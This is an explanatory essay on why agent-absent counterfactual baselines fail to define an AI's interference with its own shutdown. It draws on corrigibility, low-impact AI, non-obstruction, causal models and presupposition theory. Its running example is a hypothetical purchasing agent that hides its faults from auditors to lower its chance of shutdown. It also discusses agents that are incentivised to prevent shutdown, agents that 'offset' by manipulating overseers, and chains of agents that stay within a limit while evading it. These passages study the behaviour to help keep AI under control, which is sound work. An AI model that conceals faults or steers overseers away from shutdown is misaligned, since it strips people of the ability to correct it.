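# Agent-absent counterfactuals when judging interference with an AI system's shutdown

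## What a limit on interfering with shutdown measures

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over many steps with some independence, for example by running code, sending messages or spending money. Its overseers are the people entitled to decide whether it keeps running. A capable agent might influence that decision, and a natural way to judge whether it did is to ask what the overseers would have decided without its influence. An agent-absent counterfactual is a version of the situation with the agent, or some of its effects, removed. This method works well enough for judging a lobbyist's influence on a vote, but its meaning is much less clear for a shutdown decision, which presupposes that the agent exists. No established literature treats this difficulty under its own name. The useful results come from related work on low-impact AI, learning processes that an agent cannot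 sway, and causal modelling, which mostly addressed other problems.

### The shutdown problem

The shutdown problem is how to build a capable agent that people can reliably turn off. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) model it in three steps: the agent acts, its programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. They wanted an agent that shuts down after a press, has no incentive to prevent or cause a press, builds other agents only if those obey the button too, and otherwise does its ordinary job. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) gives the shorter version that most later work uses: the agent should (1) shut down when someone presses the button, (2) not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and (3) otherwise pursue its goals competently.

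The first two requirements would be easy to meet without the third, since an agent that does nothing meets them both. They become harder to meet when the agent has something to gain from its work. Suppose a designer gives the agent a reward c for shutting down after the button is pressed. Finishing the task is worth 10 to the agent, and the chance of a press is 0.5 if the agent leaves the button alone. The agent can give up 1 unit of its task reward to lower that chance to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9.

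- Leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c.
- Suppressing the press is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c, which is more whenever c is below 7.75.
- Provoking the press is worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9c, which is more whenever c is above 10.25.

When the reward is between 7.75 and 10.25, the agent has no reason to touch the button. These figures are only illustrative, but Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, too small a reward gives the agent an incentive to prevent shutdown, too large a reward gives it an incentive to cause shutdown, and the safe range shrinks as the agent loses less by tampering.

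Thornley's three theorems cover a wider class of agents. Under conditions that look mild, an agent that prefers one state of the button will act to bring that state about, where "prefers" need only mean that the system acts as if it had the preference. An agent with enough preferences to be useful will often have a preference about the button. And the more patient the agent, the more it will sacrifice early on to control the button later. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that the theorems show as much as they seem to. The first theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. Thorstad argues that a request to stop is itself evidence that carrying on is dangerous, so an agent with some regard for people's wishes may well change course on receiving it. This is a fair point about how common interference will be, but it does not help a developer who wants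 to forbid interference and must define it.

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested the first requirement directly in *ShutdownMod*. They inserted shutdown requests into recorded tasks and found that seven current models failed to comply 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of the time in three settings. This kind of compliance is fairly simple to check, because an order exists and the agent either stops or carries on. The second requirement concerns what happens before any order exists, when a tester has much less to look at.

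### Why the ban needs a baseline

Thornley lists some ways an agent could keep people from pressing the shutdown button. It could hide behavior they would dislike, dissuade them with misleading arguments, make promises or threats, enlist other agents, build a decoy button, or create versions of itself that ignore the real one. Developers could train the agent against each of these and still not know whether it had learned a general aversion to manipulating the button or only an aversion to each specific tactic. Thornley sees "no simple formula" that separates manipulation of the button from everything else.

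One way around the list is to look at the result. Write H for the shutdown decision, with H = 1 if the overseers shut the agent down and H = 0 if they let it run. Whatever method it uses, an agent that tries to influence the overseers does so to change the chance that H = 1. But a low chance doesn't prove interference, since a well-behaved agent is also unlikely to be shut down. Saying that an agent prevented shutdown compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the basic form of such claims as "If event c had not occurred, event e would not have occurred", and a claim of that form has no definite meaning until someone specifies the world without c.

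Both founding papers include a comparison of this kind. Thornley's agent chooses among Prevent, Leave and Cause, under which the button is pressed with probability f, g and h respectively, where f < g < h. Leave is the reference because under it people have total control over the button. Soares and colleagues similarly define one kind of manipulative act as one that makes a press less likely than some "default" act would. Both papers stipulate the reference and don't explain how to find it in a messy case.

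Call the comparison world the baseline. A limit on interference can then take this form:

|P(H = 1) − P_base(H = 1)| ≤ ε

The first term is the chance of shutdown given the agent's actual behavior, the second is the chance in the baseline, and ε is a small tolerance. Almost anything an agent does will shift its overseers' opinion a little, so a tolerance of zero would rule out nearly everything it could do. The absolute value bars limit both increases and decreases in the chance of shutdown, in line with Thornley's ban on both preventing and causing it. Thorstad drops the ban on causing shutdown, arguing that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage its own shutdown. On that view the limit is P_base(H = 1) − P(H = 1) ≤ ε, which restricts only decreases in the chance of shutdown.

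*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses a closely related formula. One of the five terms in its agent's objective penalises any increase or decrease in the agent's estimate of the probability that the off-switch works, from before its act to after it. The reference for a related penalty on side effects is a "symbolic inaction", which leaves the world as it is and which the agent cannot choose. An agent could score perfectly on the switch term and still talk its overseers out of using the switch, and a separate term for truthful messages covers part of that risk. The formula above replaces the switch with the overseers' decision, which makes it harder to set a reference. The switch's condition before the agent acts can serve as one, but the overseers may not have decided anything by then.

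The gap is also a rough measure. Soares and colleagues warn that a lower chance of a button press is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. In their example, an agent takes extra care to make a subordinate agent obey shutdown orders. This impresses the programmers, who become less likely to press the button, although nobody has manipulated them. Interference is *improper* influence on the shutdown decision or its execution, and a difference in probabilities alone doesn't show whether influence is improper. Only the choice of baseline can help make that distinction.

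### Ranking the limit above the task

A developer must also decide how to weigh the limit against the agent's work. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, explain why a fixed bonus for compliance is not enough. The bonus has to exceed the most the agent could gain on its task by defying the instruction. These gains add up across tasks, so the bonus has to grow with the number of tasks, which has no upper limit. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because infinity plus a good result is no larger than infinity plus a poor one, so the agent can no longer rank its own work.

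Benavoli and colleagues answer with a lexical ordering, in which the agent compares its options on compliance first and uses task performance only to break ties. Their model takes the overseers' instruction as given, so the ordering governs blocking or forcing a shutdown. They do not apply it to an agent that sways the overseers before they instruct it, but the extension is straightforward. Any option that breaks the limit on the gap loses to any option that respects it, however well the first would perform the task. They warn that a literal ban on killing, ranked first in this way, could forbid driving a car, because every trip carries some risk. The tolerance ε is partly meant to keep a limit on interference from paralysing the agent in the same way.

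A strict ranking settles how strong the ban is, but everything else depends on how the ban is defined. Soares and colleagues distrusted explicit penalties for manipulation for this reason. An agent that can still gain from misleading its programmers has a reason to search for unusual ways to do it that the definition doesn't cover, and they think developers should not build an agent that runs this search. Some later designs follow this advice by shaping the agent's preferences so that it gains nothing by influencing the shutdown decision, which would make a baseline unnecessary. A developer who keeps the limit has to define it well, and P_base makes up most of the definition.

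### Causal models

Causal models provide a method for working out what would have happened. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that fixes its value from its causes and from chance. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) models the shutdown problem this way. The agent first makes a decision that can affect the human's request, then decides whether to obey. The second decision affects whether the system really shuts down, which affects how well things go for the human. (The paper codes a request to shut down as H = 0, the reverse of the convention above.) Its example is a chatbot whose training rewards it for keeping people talking. The chatbot can steer the conversation so that the user never asks to stop, or it can open a new window after the user has asked.

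Steering the conversation belongs to the first link of that chain, from the agent to the request. A slightly finer diagram of that link shows the routes by which an agent can reach the decision:

```
agent (A) ---> conduct (C) ---> own information (I) ---> shutdown decision (H)
    |               |                                             ^
    |               v                                             |
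    +--------> reports (R) ---------------------------------------+
```

An arrow from one variable to another means that the first appears in the rule for the second. The agent's design shapes what it does and what it says. Its conduct affects its reports, if it is honest, and also what the overseers can find out from logs or an audit. No arrow runs directly from the agent to H, which means assuming that the overseers learn about the agent only from what it tells them and what they discover.

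An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the rule for X with the constant x and leaves every other rule unchanged. On the diagram, this means erasing the arrows that point into X, which *Causality, mediation and time* calls "surgery", Judea Pearl's word. Observing that X = x instead picks out the occasions on which X happened to take that value, and those occasions may differ from the rest in other ways. A counterfactual concerns one particular occasion. Computing it means keeping the chance events of that occasion as they were, changing a rule, and working out the consequences again.

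### A running example

Suppose an agent handles purchasing for a firm, and with probability 0.2 it commits a fault, meaning a payment it had no authority to make. If there is a fault, an independent audit finds it half the time, and the audit never raises a false alarm. Overseers shut the agent down with probability 0.9 if they know of a fault, and otherwise with probability 0.05, for reasons such as cost or general unease.

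Two agents purchase in the same way and differ only in what they report. The honest agent reports every fault, while the concealing agent always reports that all is well.

| What happens | Probability | Chance of shutdown, honest agent | Chance of shutdown, concealing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault, and the audit finds it | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Fault, and the audit misses it | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
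| No fault | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

For the honest agent, P(H = 1) = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22. For the concealing agent, P(H = 1) = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.135. The difference of 0.085 comes entirely from the middle row, where the overseers depend on the agent to tell them.

With the same figures, observing a report and intervening to set it give different probabilities of shutdown. When the honest agent reports that all is well, there is no fault, and the overseers shut it down with probability 0.05. If someone instead sets its report to "all is well" whatever it has done, faults still occur with probability 0.2, the audit still misses half of them, and the probability of shutdown is 0.135. The concealing agent has the same probability of shutdown because its reports do not depend on its conduct.

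Suppose that on one day the concealing agent committed a fault, the audit missed it and the overseers let the agent run. The counterfactual is whether they would have shut it down if it had confessed. Let one random draw between 0 and 1 stand for everything else that influences their decision that day. They shut the agent down if the draw is below 0.9 when they know of a fault, or below 0.05 when they know of none. Since they let it run, the draw was at least 0.05, and the chance that it was also below 0.9 is 0.85 / 0.95, or about 0.895. This is slightly less than 0.9 because letting the agent run is weak evidence that they were less inclined to shut it down that day.

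None of this yet shows that the concealing agent violates the limit. Its rate of 0.135 is low compared with 0.22, but a more careful agent that committed faults with probability 0.1 and reported every one would have the same rate (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.135) without doing anything wrong. The limit therefore has to compare an agent's actual rate with a baseline, and the result depends on which baseline is used. With a tolerance of 0.02, the concealing agent violates the limit if the baseline is near 0.22. If the baseline is near 0.135, the concealing agent complies, and an honest agent with the concealing agent's fault rate violates the limit. The baseline could come from a world in which nobody ever switched the agent on, or from one in which less is removed.

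## Comparing with a world in which the AI was never switched on

The simplest baseline to describe is the world in which nobody ever managed to start the agent, which can be called full absence. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) worked out the idea in most detail in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, though they were not writing about shutdown. They wanted to stop a powerful AI from changing the world much, whatever its goal, because harmless-sounding goals become dangerous when a system can achieve them by extreme means. An AI could destroy cancer cells by killing the patient, or stop spam by closing down the internet. A list of forbidden side effects would have to grow with the AI's power, so they tried to limit large effects in general, which requires a comparison with a world that lacks the AI's effects.

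### A start signal that can fail

In their design the AI starts only when a signal reaches it through a wire. On the way the signal crosses something noisy, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through and the AI comes on, and not-X is the event that the gas blocks the signal and the AI stays off. The AI then maximises

U = u − μR

Here u is the AI's success at the task, R measures how far the world given X differs from the world given not-X, and μ sets how much that difference counts. Armstrong and Levinstein put an upper bound on u but not on R, so no gain on the task can outweigh a very large impact.

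This is weaker than the strict ranking of Benavoli and colleagues because the AI still trades off its task against the penalty, and much depends on μ. Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a μ so large that the AI does nothing, then lowering it until the AI does something useful. They warn that there may be no safe range, since a million small reductions could leave the AI idle and the next could make it dangerous.

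The signal gives "the AI was never on" an ordinary physical meaning. Anyone who understands the physics can work out what would follow if the signal were blocked, without deciding what the AI's non-existence would amount to. *The mathematics of reduced impact*, a blog post with an earlier version of the idea, uses a random event that erases the AI's source code before it runs. The AI must still be able to locate this event in the world, but the post rates that as a much simpler problem than those facing other definitions. The designers can also make blocking as rare as they like, because a conditional probability such as P(V | not-X), the chance of some outcome V given that the signal failed, does not depend on how likely the failure was. The comparison therefore requires giving up almost no use of the AI.

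P(V | not-X) is calculated by conditioning on the observation that the signal failed, not by intervening to make it fail, a distinction drawn in the previous section. Armstrong and Levinstein say they chose conditioning for simplicity, and that a counterfactual supposition might be better for someone who cares about the causal consequences of X and not about what X is evidence for. The choice makes little difference in their set-up because the gas blocks signals at random. If developers instead left an AI off only when they had heard alarming news about it, the worlds with the AI off would also be the worlds with alarming news, and conditioning would count the effects of the news as effects of the AI. The random gas has no connection with the news. Up to the moment of the signal, the worlds where it fails are just like the worlds where it gets through, much as the control group in a randomised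 trial resembles the treated group. Conditioning on not-X therefore gives the same probabilities as intervening to make X false.

They do so only for someone reasoning from what was known before the signal. A running AI has overwhelming evidence that the signal got through, and if it keeps that evidence while assuming not-X, it needs a strange story to reconcile the two. *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow* compares this to a juror who must assume that the accused took no part in a gang brawl, despite having seen the accused's gang tattoo and knowing that every member of the gang took part. A juror who keeps all of this evidence ends up believing in something like a mad tattooist who works on people in their sleep. *Reduced impact AI*, another early post, avoids such stories by computing both probabilities from background knowledge that predates the AI's start, and by requiring the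 AI to consider worlds in which it never ran.

### Where the AI's existence gets in the way

Comparing the two worlds in full detail is useless, because every event moves atoms about and small differences grow. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits on the morning of a very close election, which tips the result. They do not count this as high impact, because many other small events could have done the same and nobody could have predicted which way the vote would go. They care about differences that someone could predict from knowing whether the AI was switched on.

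So they describe each world by a long list of broad, varied measurements: the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io, the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and millions or billions more. Two worlds count as the same if all their measurements agree. Writing V_w for the list of values in a world w, they propose

R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | not-X)|

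which is the largest difference that the AI's being on makes to the probability of any one list of values. (As a difference between probabilities this R cannot exceed 1, whatever they say about leaving R unbounded, so μ has to be large enough to do the work.) The list does not need to capture what people value. Its purpose is to make it very hard for an AI to take over anything important without disturbing some measurement on it.

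Armstrong and Levinstein note that the list cannot include anything tied too directly to X, such as the AI's own electricity consumption. If that were the only measurement, it would be positive given X and zero given not-X, so the AI's existence alone would make R equal 1, however well the AI behaved. A whole country's consumption can stay on the list if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from noise.

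The same problem affects each of their other ways of measuring the difference. One asks whether knowing X changes the expected value of any of a large set of utility functions, which are numerical rankings of outcomes. That set has to exclude any function that depends directly on whether X happened. Another compares the two whole probability distributions. The usual tool for this is Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a distribution P lies from another, Q, by averaging log(P(w)/Q(w)) over worlds w, weighted by their probability under P. It fails here because worlds in which the signal failed have positive probability given not-X and zero probability given X, so the ratio's denominator is zero and the divergence from the X distribution is infinite. An AI that did nothing would get the same infinite score as one that conquered the world. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest other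 measures that stay finite, but leave open whether they would work.

Removing variables from the list is not enough, because people also react to the AI's existence. A report that a powerful AI is running could affect economic policy or the course of AI research whatever the AI does. *Reduced impact AI* proposes a "box" that keeps people from seeing that the AI is on, so that any visible effect comes from the AI's decisions and not from its mere presence. Boxing usually means confining an AI to stop it from acting, but this box is meant to give the AI "some privacy". After an hour, the AI's mind is overwritten and someone shakes the room vigorously, so that an AI that chooses to leave no trace can succeed.

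None of these adjustments works for a limit on interference with shutdown. The shutdown decision H is tied to X at least as closely as the electricity bill is, since nobody has to decide about an agent that never started, so Armstrong and Levinstein's rule would remove it from the list. Boxing is even less suitable, because overseers who cannot see that an agent is running have no reason to consider stopping it. The penalty also rewards an AI for minimising the traces of its own activity, which is what a limit on interference is meant to prevent. In the purchasing example, the agent that always reports that all is well leaves fewer signs of itself than the agent that confesses. This is not a flaw in the method for its intended purpose, which is to prevent large changes to the world, because hiding is then harmless unless the AI uses it as cover for such a change.

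### Comparing what people can achieve

Non-obstruction is another comparison between having an AI on and leaving it off, and it looks at people's prospects instead of at a list of measurements. It begins with a person deciding whether to activate an AI. Let S be a set of goals the person might turn out to have. For each goal G, let pol(G) be the plan the person would follow to achieve it, and let π be the way the AI will behave once it is running. Write V_G for how well the person can expect to do by the standard of G. The AI is non-obstructive for S if

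V_G(on; pol(G), π) ≥ V_G(off; pol(G), π) for every goal G in S

so that switching it on makes the person no worse off for any goal in the set. The inequality can allow a small shortfall, and the comparison covers a limited time, such as a year.

For example, in a small game, a person who leaves the AI off can choose between donuts and dogs. If they switch it on, the AI brings about pancakes regardless of what they want. Someone who likes pancakes best gains, but someone who prefers dogs can no longer get them, so the AI obstructs that goal. An AI that hands over money and turns itself off obstructs hardly any goals.

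*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) distinguishes two uses of a no-action baseline. Work on side effects uses it to measure and limit an agent's impact, while other work uses it as a level of performance to judge the agent against. Armstrong and Levinstein's approach is of the first kind, and non-obstruction is of the second. Non-obstruction allows an AI to change the world by any amount if people can still do at least as well as they could without it, which is a much looser demand than leaving a billion measurements unaffected.

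It also detects some manipulation without defining manipulation. If an AI steers a person into buying blue shoes regardless of which shoes they wanted, the person ends up worse off by the standard of most tastes they might have had. Similarly, an agent that made itself impossible to shut down would obstruct everyone whose goals require it to stop.

Milder interference can still count as non-obstructive. Suppose the purchasing agent's work is worth 10 to the firm each month, compared with 0 for buying by hand. A fault the firm knows about costs it 5, because it recovers most of the money, and a fault it never learns of costs c. As before, faults happen with probability 0.2 and the audit finds half of them. Leaving aside whatever follows a shutdown, the honest agent is worth 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 9. The concealing agent is worth 10 − 0.1 × 5 − 0.1c = 9.5 − 0.1c, which stays above zero until c reaches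 95. With c at 50, the firm gets 4.5 a month from an agent that hides half its faults, and that agent counts as non-obstructive for the goal of saving money. This concealment therefore counts as obstructive only when the hidden faults cost the firm more than the agent's work brings in. The comparison doesn't show whether overseers kept control of the shutdown decision, since an agent can deceive people and still leave them richer than they would have been without it.

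The definition also needs an exclusion like Armstrong and Levinstein's. Every AI, however well it behaves, obstructs the goal that nobody ever activate an AI, so S must exclude that goal.

### What else happens when the AI fails to start

People in the absent world would respond to the AI's failure to switch on, so that world differs from the actual one by more than the missing agent. Armstrong and Levinstein mention in a footnote that if the signal fails, humans "will likely just try turning it on again". *Humans get different counterfactuals*, a post they cite for a remedy, describes this reaction and a stranger one. The designers have made the failure extremely unlikely, so when it happens people may conclude that their whole picture of the world is wrong and behave erratically, which would make the absent world a poor baseline.

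The remedy is to add a second, more likely way for the signal to fail. The signal first passes through an event Y, which blocks it one time in a hundred, and then through X, which blocks it with tiny probability ε. People can't tell which of the two stopped it. If ε is one in a million, someone who sees that the AI has not started should put the chance that Y was responsible at about 0.9999. A one-in-a-hundred fault is no cause for panic, and because people can expect it now and then, they can decide beforehand what to do and commit to not simply trying again. The AI still compares its world with the one where X blocks the signal, but people in that world now act as though a routine fault had occurred.

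This works on panic, and it can delay a restart for as long as people keep their commitment. It does not settle what they should commit to. A firm that depends on automated purchasing and cannot start one agent will very probably start another, perhaps the same product from the same developer. Agents from one developer tend to share their training and so their habits. If the substitute has the same habit of concealment, the comparison says nothing about concealment. The running example gives the figures, using 0.22 as the chance of shutdown for an honest agent and 0.135 for a concealing one:

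| Agent in use | Its replacement in the absent world | P(H = 1) | P_base(H = 1) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Honest | Concealing | 0.22 | 0.135 | 0.085 |
| Concealing | Honest | 0.135 | 0.22 | 0.085 |
| Concealing | Concealing | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0 |

With a tolerance of 0.02, a concealing agent whose replacement would also conceal complies perfectly. An honest agent with the same prospective replacement breaks the limit, because it lets its overseers shut it down more often than its substitute would have. (A limit that forbids only decreases in the chance of shutdown would spare the honest agent, but it would still pass the concealing one.)

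If nobody knows which kind of replacement the firm would get, the verdict depends on a guess at q, the probability that the replacement would be honest. The baseline is then 0.135 + 0.085q. The concealing agent breaks the two-sided limit only if q is above about 0.24, and the honest agent complies only if q is above about 0.76. Between those values, both agents break it. These thresholds reflect the market for purchasing software, not what either agent did to its overseers.

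Restricting attention to cases in which the overseers did face a shutdown decision makes this worse, because it selects for worlds in which the absent agent had a substitute. If the start signal failed and the overseers still had to decide whether to shut an agent down, the best explanation is that they restarted this one or started another. The baseline in *Reduced impact AI* has the same problem with messages. In that baseline, random noise produces a message in the AI's place, but anyone who saw a coherent message would conclude that the AI had come on some other way, perhaps because of a stray cosmic ray.

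This problem is worse for non-obstruction, where critics of the definition have described it as an "infinite hall of mirrors". Suppose people respond to a failed start by switching on another, very similar AI. The "off" world for the first AI then contains the second. If the second is also supposed to be non-obstructive, its own "off" world contains a third, and so on. People's prospects then look almost the same whether the first AI is on or off. The chain stops only when the imagined people give up, and those still trying after several hundred failures would be unrepresentative, because they would be people who enjoy rebooting AIs.

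Applying the chain to a limit on interference causes two problems. If the chain never ends, any habit shared by all the agents satisfies the limit. The gap is zero at every step whether all the agents conceal or all confess, so the limit cannot distinguish the two cases. If the chain does end, the gaps allowed at each step can add up. Suppose the last replacement reports every fault, the one before it hides one fault in five, the one before that hides two in five, and so on. Each agent's chance of shutdown is 0.017 below that of its own replacement, which is within the tolerance of 0.02. Five steps up the chain, the agent actually in use hides every fault, yet no agent has broken the limit. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge the same type of danger, in which a series of low-impact AIs together have a large impact although no single one does. Their fix is to make each AI indifferent to whether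 the others exist.

They also propose to deal with restarts by adapting *Acausal trade barriers*, a post about keeping two AIs from cooperating when they have no contact with each other. The method in the post subtracts from an AI's score the score's expected value given not-X, so that the AI gets no credit for anything that would have happened without it. A limit on interference already subtracts in this way. Subtracting does not help if the amount subtracted includes a restarted agent's influence, because the more closely that agent copies the original, the more completely their influences cancel.

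The natural reply is to stipulate a more sensible absent world. Defenders of non-obstruction say "off" should mean what the designers would reasonably manage with their own abilities over, say, a month, with no similar AI to fall back on. This is reasonable for their purpose, since they use the definition to think about what people want from an AI they can correct, not as a rule for an AI to calculate with. But it isn't enough for a numerical limit. The most likely response to a failed start is to turn to a similar AI, so a baseline that excludes this no longer describes what would have happened. It also removes the only thing in the absent world that overseers could have shut down.

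### What full absence measures well

Comparing with a world without the agent works for things that exist whether or not the agent does. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, class Armstrong and Levinstein's comparison as an "initial inaction baseline", meaning a world in which the agent has never acted. The main alternative is the state of the world when the agent started. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) explains that an agent that has to keep the world close to its starting state will interfere with changes caused by people and nature. The inaction baseline avoids this because those changes also happen in the world without the agent, so the agent is not penalized for them.

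Several things that matter to a shutdown decision would exist without the agent. The firm's auditors check payments that people make as well as the agent's, and the off-switch for the computer room and the budget for security staff both predate the agent. If the auditors would find half of all faults without the agent but find only 30% with it, someone should explain the difference. That drop lowers the concealing agent's chance of shutdown from 0.135 to 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.101. Comparing with full absence would reveal the weakened audit, and nobody would have to say what the overseers would have decided about an agent that wasn't there. The comparison would miss the false reports, which have no counterpart in a world without the agent.

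The comparison should also look at particular occasions, because averages can hide interference. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) describes an agent in a room with a vase, which a person has a 10% chance of entering. The agent ought to leave the person alone when they come in and leave the vase alone when they don't, and only a comparison with the same chance events in both worlds requires both. The same problem arises with an auditor who drops in on one day in ten. An agent could turn the auditor away when it had something to hide and invite them in on a day when it didn't. The auditor would still visit one day in ten on average, and only a day-by-day comparison would show that the agent had chosen the days.

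An agent penalized for departures from the world in which it is absent has a reason to push things back toward that world, even things that exist in both. Researchers call this offsetting. In a standard example, the agent's task is to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so after collecting its reward, the agent can reduce its penalty by letting the vase break. *Low impact*, a reference page on the subject, describes how an AI told to cure cancer with minimal impact might edit the programmers overseeing it so that they do whatever they would have done had it stayed idle.

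Offsetting could undermine oversight. Suppose the honest purchasing agent reports a fault and the firm responds by doubling its audit budget. The budget grew only because the agent ran and told the truth, so the increase counts as the agent's impact under full absence. An agent under a symmetric penalty would have a reason to talk the firm into cutting the budget back. Penalising only changes that weaken the overseers would remove that reason, but someone would have to decide which changes weaken them. The world without the agent also need not be a good one to return to. Armstrong and Levinstein assume that an AI nobody turned on has very little impact, but *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) points out that doing nothing is not always the safe policy. For example, a firm that never started the agent might have had no audit at all.

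## Why the shutdown decision has no value in that world

An audit or an off-switch exists both in the world with the agent and in the world without it, so it can be compared across the two. The shutdown decision H is different because it is a decision about the agent, and this leads to an objection.

1. The limit |P(H = 1) − P_base(H = 1)| ≤ ε applies to an agent only if P_base(H = 1) is a definite number.
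2. P_base(H = 1) is a definite number only if H takes one of its two values on each occasion in the baseline world.
3. H = 1 means that the overseers shut this agent down, and H = 0 means that they let it run.
4. Under full absence this agent never runs, so its overseers neither shut it down nor let it run.
5. H therefore has no value in the baseline world, and the limit neither permits nor forbids anything.

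The first three lines follow from the definitions, so a defender of full absence has to reject line 4 or find some way round line 5. There are three versions of the objection, and they rest on different assumptions:

- (a) The phrase "the decision whether to shut down this agent" refers to nothing if there is no agent.
- (b) In the causal model, the rule that fixes H lacks an input.
- (c) Any value supplied by stipulation answers a different question from the one the limit was meant to ask.

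Philosophers of language have worked on the problem behind (a) for more than a century, and medical statisticians have a well-developed account of the problem behind (b) and (c). Neither group was studying AI shutdown, so applying their results to it is a further step.

### Nothing for the decision to be about

Russell (1905), in *On Denoting*, observed that a phrase such as "the present King of France" has the form of a description but describes nobody. He took the sentence "The King of France is bald" to be false, because part of what it asserts is that France has a king. P. F. Strawson replied in 1950 that the sentence takes the king's existence for granted without asserting it, a relation now called presupposition. Cohen (2008) explains in *Strawson*, a set of lecture notes, that if France has no king, the sentence is neither true nor false on Strawson's view, because the speaker has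 failed to pick out anyone to call bald.

"The overseers shut the agent down" presupposes that there is an agent, as "the King of France" presupposes a king. It also presupposes that the agent was running, because verbs of stopping presuppose that something was going on beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) gives the example "China has stopped stockpiling metals", which presupposes that China used to stockpile them. Presuppositions usually survive when the speaker negates the sentence or turns it into a question, which is a standard test for them. "The overseers didn't shut the agent down" and "Did the overseers shut the agent down?" both still suggest that the agent was running. On Strawson's view, then, neither "they shut it down" nor "they let it run" has a truth value in a world where the agent never ran, and H has no value there either.

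The baseline claim is a conditional, however, and conditionals can change what a sentence presupposes. The linguist Lauri Karttunen showed in the 1970s that the first half of a conditional can supply what the second half takes for granted. Someone who says "If there is a knave, then the knave stole the tarts" has not committed themselves to there being a knave. Two claims about the purchasing agent differ in just this respect:

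- If the agent had reported its faults, the overseers would have shut it down.
- If nobody had ever switched the agent on, the overseers would have shut it down.

The first claim is conditional on an agent running, which its second half requires. The second claim is about stopping an agent, even though its condition is that no agent is running.

A defender of full absence might side with Russell against Strawson, whose theory allows sentences that are neither true nor false. Cohen regards this as the theory's key weakness. On Russell's view, "the overseers shut the agent down" and "the overseers let the agent run" are both false in the absent world. Because the first is false, H seems to be 0, but H = 0 means that the second is true. H is a two-valued variable, so exactly one of the two sentences must be true for it to have a value.

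Ordinary speech doesn't give H a value either. People say things like "They never shut it down, because there was no agent". Some linguists explain such remarks by a special use of "not" that rejects the presupposition, which would make this one true. But then "They never let it run, because there was no agent" is also true. Version (a) therefore doesn't depend on Strawson being right about truth values, because each of these accounts treats H = 1 and H = 0 alike when there is no agent.

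### Broome's argument about never existing

In a similar argument from population ethics, Broome (1993), in *Goodness is reducible to betterness*, argues that existing cannot be better for a person than never having existed. If living were better for a woman than never living, then never living would have been worse for her. But if she had never lived, there would have been "no her for it to be worse for".

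Broome's conclusion is narrow. He accepts that it can be better for a living person to go on living than to die now, because she leads a life either way. He also accepts that a world in which someone lives can be better than one in which she doesn't, because that compares the worlds, not how well off she is in each. Both points carry over to shutdown. Overseers can compare stopping an agent that is already running with letting it continue. A firm can also compare how well it does with the agent and without it, as non-obstruction does. The problem arises only when comparing what the overseers decide about the agent in each world.

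Not all philosophers accept Broome's argument. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2010) defend a middle position, on which existing can be better for a person who exists, although not existing would not have been worse for her. The comparison requires her to exist, so it holds only in the world where she does. This may be a good answer about the value of life, but it doesn't help with shutdown. It makes no claim about how things would be for her in the world where she doesn't exist, and P_base(H = 1) is a claim about such a world.

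Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2015), in *On the social and personal value of existence*, go further and argue that never existing can be worse for someone. Others on that side, such as Melinda Roberts and Matthew Adler, assign a person a wellbeing of zero in worlds without her. Zero is a plausible wellbeing level for a life with nothing good or bad in it, but a shutdown decision has no such neutral point. The 0 in H = 0 is a label, and Carey and Everitt use the opposite one, so a modeller who filled in the missing decision with zero in their notation would be representing the overseers as having asked for shutdown.

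### A rule without its input

The same problem arises in a causal model, though a defender could say that such a model needs only variables and rules and dismiss all this as a quirk of English. In the diagram of the shutdown decision, H depends on the agent's reports (R) and what the overseers find out for themselves (I). Intervening to remove the agent leaves the rule for H in place, but that rule covers cases in which R and I carry information about an agent, and neither does in the world without the agent.

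It is easy to miss that the shutdown decision has no value in a world without the purchasing agent, because the rule may produce a number anyway. The overseers know of no fault in that world, so their rule gives 0.05. But whoever wrote the rule was thinking of overseers with a running agent that had no known faults. The 0.05 reflects those overseers' worries about cost and their general unease, and they have nothing to be uneasy about when no agent is running.

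Medical statisticians have met this problem in trials where patients die. In *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, Rubin (2006) describes working in the early 1990s on a drug for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease. The trial was to measure patients' quality of life after two years by their lung capacity, but many died before then. People on the project tried to treat the dead patients' scores as missing data, which statisticians can often estimate. Rubin objected that such scores are "not missing; they are undefined". *Causal Inference with Truncation-by-Death and Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) makes the same distinction between censoring, where an outcome exists but nobody recorded it, and truncation by death, where no outcome exists.

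If P_base(H = 1) were merely unknown, developers could estimate it from similar firms or by interviewing the overseers, but more data can't provide a value if it is undefined.

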